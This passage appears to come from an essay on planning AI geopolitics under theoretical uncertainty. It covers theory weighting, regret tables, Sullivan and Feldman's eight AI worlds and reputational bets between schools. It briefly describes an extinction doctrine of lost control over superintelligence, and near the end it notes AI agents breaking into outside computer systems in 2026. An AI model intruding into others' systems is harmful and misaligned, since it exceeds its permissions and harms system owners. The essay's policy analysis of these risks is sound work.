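Novelty doesn't make any particular outcome more likely. A forecast of doom needs evidence that people would lose control of AI, and a forecast of dominance needs evidence that a lead would last and could overcome nuclear deterrence. A forecast of calm needs evidence too, for example that AI will spread slowly. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) starts from deep uncertainty and describes five quite different scenarios, including some in which capabilities plateau.

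Even the case for caution about forecasting AI relies on precedent. In his newsletter *Import AI 463*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) cites law professor Matthew Tokson's point that people have a very poor record of predicting how technologies will be built and used. That record is a good reason to doubt forecasts about AI only if the history of other technologies applies to it.

### Humility with and without a forecast

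A forecaster who raises her estimate from 2% to 3.3% because she is uncertain has given an answer that others can score. People also often say that the future is too uncertain and give no estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor fall somewhere in between. They describe what they consider the median outcome and make predictions that could prove them wrong, but they don't give probabilities. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they think probabilities of AI risk lack the kind of data insurers use to set prices. That is true, and it is a good reason to distrust a precise figure. But their claim that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse is also a forecast, and it rests on no better data.

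Chatham House recommends AI policies for middle powers, such as specializing in one part of the supply chain, but treats the question of which AGI scenario is most likely as beyond its scope. This is reasonable if the policies would be worthwhile in every scenario. But suppose a policy costs $5 million and brings a benefit worth $100 million in only one of them. Recommending it makes sense only if that scenario is at least 5% likely, so anyone who recommends it is implicitly making a rough forecast.

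The same problem arises with older theories. Goldstein, in *The Past and the Future*, projects long historical cycles forward but insists that societies can choose to change the pattern. They surely can, but unless he also says how likely they are to do so, a missed projection can't count against the theory. Drezner concedes in a footnote that IR theorists could respond to a more complex world by being more modest about prediction. They could do this by giving wider ranges instead of declining to predict.

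Sullivan and Feldman, writing in Foreign Affairs in 2026, argue that governments should account for uncertainty about AI in their plans as well as their forecasts. According to a summary by UDLAP, a Mexican university, they advise governments to choose a base case and then test their policies against more dangerous scenarios. For example, a government that expects AI to spread slowly would still check whether its nuclear forces could survive a sudden breakthrough by a rival.

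## Making strategy when theories disagree

Governments have to decide on chip exports, data-centre security and talks with rivals long before scholars agree which theory of world politics is right. They can combine the theories into one account, average the forecasts made with them, or look for a policy that would have tolerable results whichever theory is right.

### Combining mechanisms from rival theories

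Analytic eclecticism combines causal mechanisms from rival theories to address one practical problem. A mechanism is a process that links a cause to an effect, as when fear of a growing rival leads a state to arm. *Analytic Eclecticism in the Study of World Politics* (Sil and Katzenstein 2010) argues that scholars should start from problems governments face, and criticizes each school for reducing these problems to the part it knows how to study. Realists ask how the balance of power affects the risk of war and liberals ask how trade affects cooperation, but an official has to deal with both at once.

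One example is Jervis's explanation of the security community among the rich democracies. Jervis thought no single school could account for it, so he combined changes in the cost of war, the rewards of conquest and people's values. He also described how these causes depend on history. For instance, prosperity now depends less on territory, so the winner of a war of conquest would gain less relative to the war's cost.

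Sil and Katzenstein expect a scholar to use mechanisms that existing research has shown to matter, explain how they interact, and be clear about the standard of evidence for each part of the argument. This is much harder than choosing whatever fits. They don't want to merge the schools into a single theory.

The planned US-China channel for reporting AI incidents can illustrate the difference between combining theories and choosing whichever one fits the outcome. Someone choosing a theory to fit the outcome would explain a warning by the shared danger and silence by rivalry. An eclectic argument might be that a government will warn its rival if it expects to need warnings in return, unless the warning would reveal a valuable capability. The expectation of return warnings comes from institutionalism, and the exception comes from realism. A prompt warning that revealed a valuable hacking method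 would be evidence against this argument.

Critics object that nobody can refute an eclectic theory. If each of three mechanisms can raise, lower or not affect the chance of an event, there are 27 combinations (3³), and some of them will fit whatever happens. Sil and Katzenstein reply that eclectic work is more exposed to criticism than other work because it has no "protective belt", the philosopher Imre Lakatos's term for the assumptions that scholars adjust to save a theory's core. But a scholar can also save an eclectic theory by swapping one mechanism for another after a failed forecast. Scholars can answer the objection only if they state, before the event, the mechanisms and the conditions under which each applies.

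Parsons (2015), in *Before eclecticism*, criticizes calls for eclecticism for playing down competition between schools by suggesting that each answers a different part of the question. He thinks scholars should compare rival accounts of the same events before combining them. A contributor to the IR blog Duck of Minerva shares Sil and Katzenstein's dislike of rigid schools but prefers the term "structured pluralism", because "eclectic" can also mean indiscriminate.

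There is little direct evidence that eclectic scholarship improves forecasts. Sil and Katzenstein cite Tetlock's finding that "foxes" forecast better than "hedgehogs", but they did not assess the accuracy of the books they offer as models. They also cite Scott Page's research on how groups with diverse perspectives outperform like-minded ones, but that research supports asking a realist and an institutionalist separately and pooling their answers at least as well as it supports eclectic scholarship. *The Myth of the Eclectic IR Scholar*, based on a 2020 survey of nearly 2,000 scholars, reports that those who belong to no school vary greatly in their theoretical beliefs.

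### Weighting the theories

A forecaster can pool the answers by giving each theory a weight. The probability of an event E is then

P(E) = Σ w × P(E | theory)

Here w is a theory's weight, P(E | theory) is the probability a forecaster using that theory would give E, and Σ means adding up the results for all theories. The weights must add up to 1.

In a hypothetical case, a realist might put the chance that the United States and China will sign a binding limit on advanced AI by the end of 2030 at 5%, an institutionalist at 30% and a constructivist at 15%.

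| Weights (realism, institutionalism, constructivism) | Chance of a binding limit |
|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 8.5% |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 14.5% |
| One third each | 16.7% |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 22% |

Moving 10 points of weight from realism to institutionalism raises the forecast by 2.5 points (0.1 × (30 − 5)). If the three forecasters had said 10%, 12% and 14%, the same change would raise it by only 0.2 points. People who disagree about theory should therefore check first whether their forecasts differ enough for the weights to matter.

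The formula treats the theories as alternatives, although several mechanisms can operate at once. A weight is better interpreted as trust in the forecasters who use a theory than as the probability that the theory is true. The result also always falls between the lowest and highest forecasts, here 5% and 30%, so no set of weights will correct a mistake that all three forecasters share.

Ideally, forecasters would weight each school by its forecasting record, but the records are too thin and too hard to compare. A forecaster who weights the schools equally is admitting this, and she should also report how much her forecast changes under other reasonable weights.

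### Choosing without trusted weights

A government that doesn't trust any weights can still compare policies by regret. The regret of a policy in a given future is the gap between its result and the result of the best policy for that future. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

The next table applies this rule to three policies. "Race" means spending mainly on being first to develop more capable AI, "spread" means getting existing AI into wide use at home and abroad, and "protect" means making AI infrastructure and defences harder to disable. The scores are invented, and regrets are in brackets.

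| Policy | Fast progress, hard to copy | Fast progress, easy to copy | Slow progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 90 (0) | 20 (40) | 30 (50) | 50 |
| Spread | 20 (70) | 50 (10) | 80 (0) | 70 |
| Protect | 60 (30) | 60 (0) | 50 (30) | 30 |

"Protect" is the best policy in only one of the three futures, but it wins because a government that chooses it will never be more than 30 points worse off than it could have been.

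The rule ignores probabilities, so an unlikely future can decide the answer. Suppose a government thinks slow progress has probability p and the other two futures are equally likely. "Spread" then earns 35 + 45p points on average and "protect" earns 60 − 10p, so "spread" is better if p is above about 45%. ("Race" always has a lower average than "protect".) To choose between "spread" and "protect", the government needs to know only whether slow progress is more or less than about 45% likely, and people who disagree about the exact probability may still agree on that.

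The choice can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the list also includes a government takeover of the AI laboratories, worth 130 points in the first future and nothing in the others. Its largest regret is 80, so it would not be chosen. But it raises the best possible result in the first future, which increases the largest regret of "protect" to 70 and leaves that of "race" at 50. "Race" becomes the choice, even though the results for "race" and "protect" are the same as before. An official could therefore steer the choice by adding an extreme option to the list.

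### Plans for several AI futures

The best-known proposal for planning across AI futures comes from Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who has built AI systems for the government. Their Foreign Affairs essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), asks whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or level off with uneven abilities, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on using AI and imitating American advances.

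Three questions with two possible answers each give eight possible worlds. Once officials have chosen one as their base case, Sullivan and Feldman want them to identify which policies would work in several worlds, which could be reversed, and which would do damage if the base case were wrong. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs of a shift from one world to another.

Computing power, energy, research and skilled people are useful in most of the eight worlds. Export controls are harder to judge. In the worlds where China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten controls as far as officials can enforce them if superintelligence is possible and copying is hard. If progress levels off and copying is easy, they think controls would bring less benefit and might even weaken America's position in the contest to spread its technology. The effect of chip controls also depends on why copying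 is easy. They would be nearly useless if China had good chips of its own, but could still delay China if it was copying by theft or by training models on the answers of American ones.

Sullivan and Feldman don't say how likely each world is, and officials can't work it out just by multiplying separate probabilities. Suppose there is a 40% chance that superintelligence is possible, a 50% chance that copying is hard and a 50% chance that China races. If these were independent, the most dangerous world, which combines all three, would have a 10% chance. But Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost at once if the United States reached superintelligence. If China would race in 80% of the cases where superintelligence is possible and 30% of the others, the overall chance of a race would still be 50%, but the chance of the most dangerous world would be 16% (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8).

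In 2025 a RAND team led by Barry Pavel also described eight scenarios for how AGI could affect the rise and fall of nations. The team treated the degree of centralization in AGI development as crucial to the outcome. Sullivan and Feldman discuss centralization as a policy choice, but it is not one of their three questions.

Frelinger and Mueller propose a single strategy, "AGI Rideout", for every path to AGI. It resembles "protect" in the table, since it is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's rapidly changing AI-enabled forces. They hope this would deter conflict without disrupting American progress, and keep as many options as possible open for later leaders.

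Improving American defences is attractive because a rival gains less from attacking an industry that can recover. It would also help against terrorists and criminals. However, a rival might see better defences as preparation for an attack, which is the usual security dilemma. The strategy also assumes that the defender can find countermeasures in time.

People who expect AI to give its first owner overwhelming power would reject that last assumption. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine and describes two alternatives. Under the extinction doctrine, people lose control of superintelligence, and humanity dies out or loses power for good. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over many human tasks but does not overturn the balance of power or end civilization. Many experts hedge across these doctrines,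 according to the survey.

Believers in the dominance doctrine and believers in the extinction doctrine largely agree on how fast AI will progress, but disagree about whether its operators can control it. Faster progress would therefore count against the replacement doctrine but do little to settle the argument between the other two. To settle that argument, a government would need evidence about control. The replacement doctrine is the least useful for choosing a policy, because it covers both optimists and people who fear mass manipulation and extreme concentration of power.

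### The costs and gaps of hedging

Hedges cost money. If that expense lowered the score of "protect" by 20 points in every future, its largest regret would rise to 50, the same as that of "race". With any larger reduction, "race" would have the smaller largest regret. Supporters of a hedge therefore have to estimate what it costs as well as its benefits. Hedges can also take time. A developer with a four-month lead who spends two months on extra security has given up half the lead, which matters a great deal under the dominance doctrine but very little under the replacement doctrine.

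Some policies also exclude each other. If a rival could steal a decisive advantage, a government should keep its best models secret. If copying is easy, Sullivan and Feldman suggest that releasing safe versions for anyone to use may be the better choice, so that other countries adopt American systems instead of Chinese ones. A government that is unsure which is true has a reason to choose secrecy, because it can release a model later but can't recall one that people have downloaded. However, Chinese systems may become standard abroad while it waits.

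The conflict between the dominance and extinction doctrines is worse, because the first gives its believers reason to race and the second gives them reason to stop everyone from racing. A compromise at half speed could be too slow to win and still too fast to be safe. A regret table can hide this problem if its author gives the compromise a decent score in every future without explaining why it would do well in each.

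Scenario sets may also leave out what happens. A planner in 1985 could have drawn up eight scenarios from the strength of the Soviet economy, the pace of the arms race and the unity of NATO, and the Soviet Union would still have existed in all of them. None of Sullivan and Feldman's three questions concerns American politics, although Amadori and colleagues note that a state might win the AI race and then fail to stay stable at home. Sullivan and Feldman also expect loss of control to be a smaller concern if AI stops short of superintelligence. But in 2026, before anyone had built superintelligence, AI agents were breaking into outside computer systems.

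Sullivan and Feldman accept that officials will have to add new questions and revise the worlds as evidence comes in. This is sensible, but it works only if someone notices early enough that a possible future is missing. Governments can also keep some money and staff uncommitted, which helps in futures that nobody has listed.

### Bets between rival schools

Better evidence about the theories would make all these choices easier. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools design tests together and negotiate "Bayesian reputational bets", in which each side states its probability in advance and accepts how much the result should change people's trust in its theory. They also propose "Lakatosian scorecards", which would give the schools a reason to honour their bets instead of revising secondary assumptions to protect their theories.

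Tetlock and colleagues say a good question should be neither hopelessly hard nor too easy, and clear enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what the words mean. The three questions below are meant to meet both standards. The probabilities are guesses at what a member of each school might say, and real scholars would have to supply their own.

| Question | Realist | Institutionalist | Constructivist |
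|---|---|---|---|
| By 31 December 2028, will inspectors have visited an AI data centre in both the United States and China under an agreement between the two governments? | 3% | 15% | 7% |
| By 31 December 2028, will either government have publicly confirmed warning the other, through their AI incident channel, about a system built in its own country? | 15% | 50% | 40% |
| By 31 December 2029, will both governments have published a single agreed text saying that a human must approve every use of lethal force by an AI system? | 10% | 25% | 50% |

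Only official statements would count, and the answer would be "no" if the channel had been abolished. In the last question, constructivists have three years to see the kind of joint text that did not appear in the autumn of 2026.

Suppose someone starts by trusting the three schools equally. If the governments publish the text on lethal force, constructivism's weight rises from 33% to 59% (0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.25 + 0.5)). If they don't, it falls to 23%. The bolder a school's forecast, the more its weight rises if the forecast is right and falls if it is wrong.

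Each school would have to agree on who represents it, because a realist who dislikes the result can always say that the realist who made the bet misunderstood realism. Several named scholars from each school could give probabilities, and the median would be used as that school's forecast.

Three questions would still provide only modest evidence. If all three answers are "no", the best result for realists, realism's weight would rise from 33% to about 55%, assuming the questions are independent. They are not, because a general breakdown in relations would produce "no" on all three, so the true rise should be smaller. Even the full rise would lower the equal-weights forecast of a binding limit on advanced AI only from about 17% to 13%.
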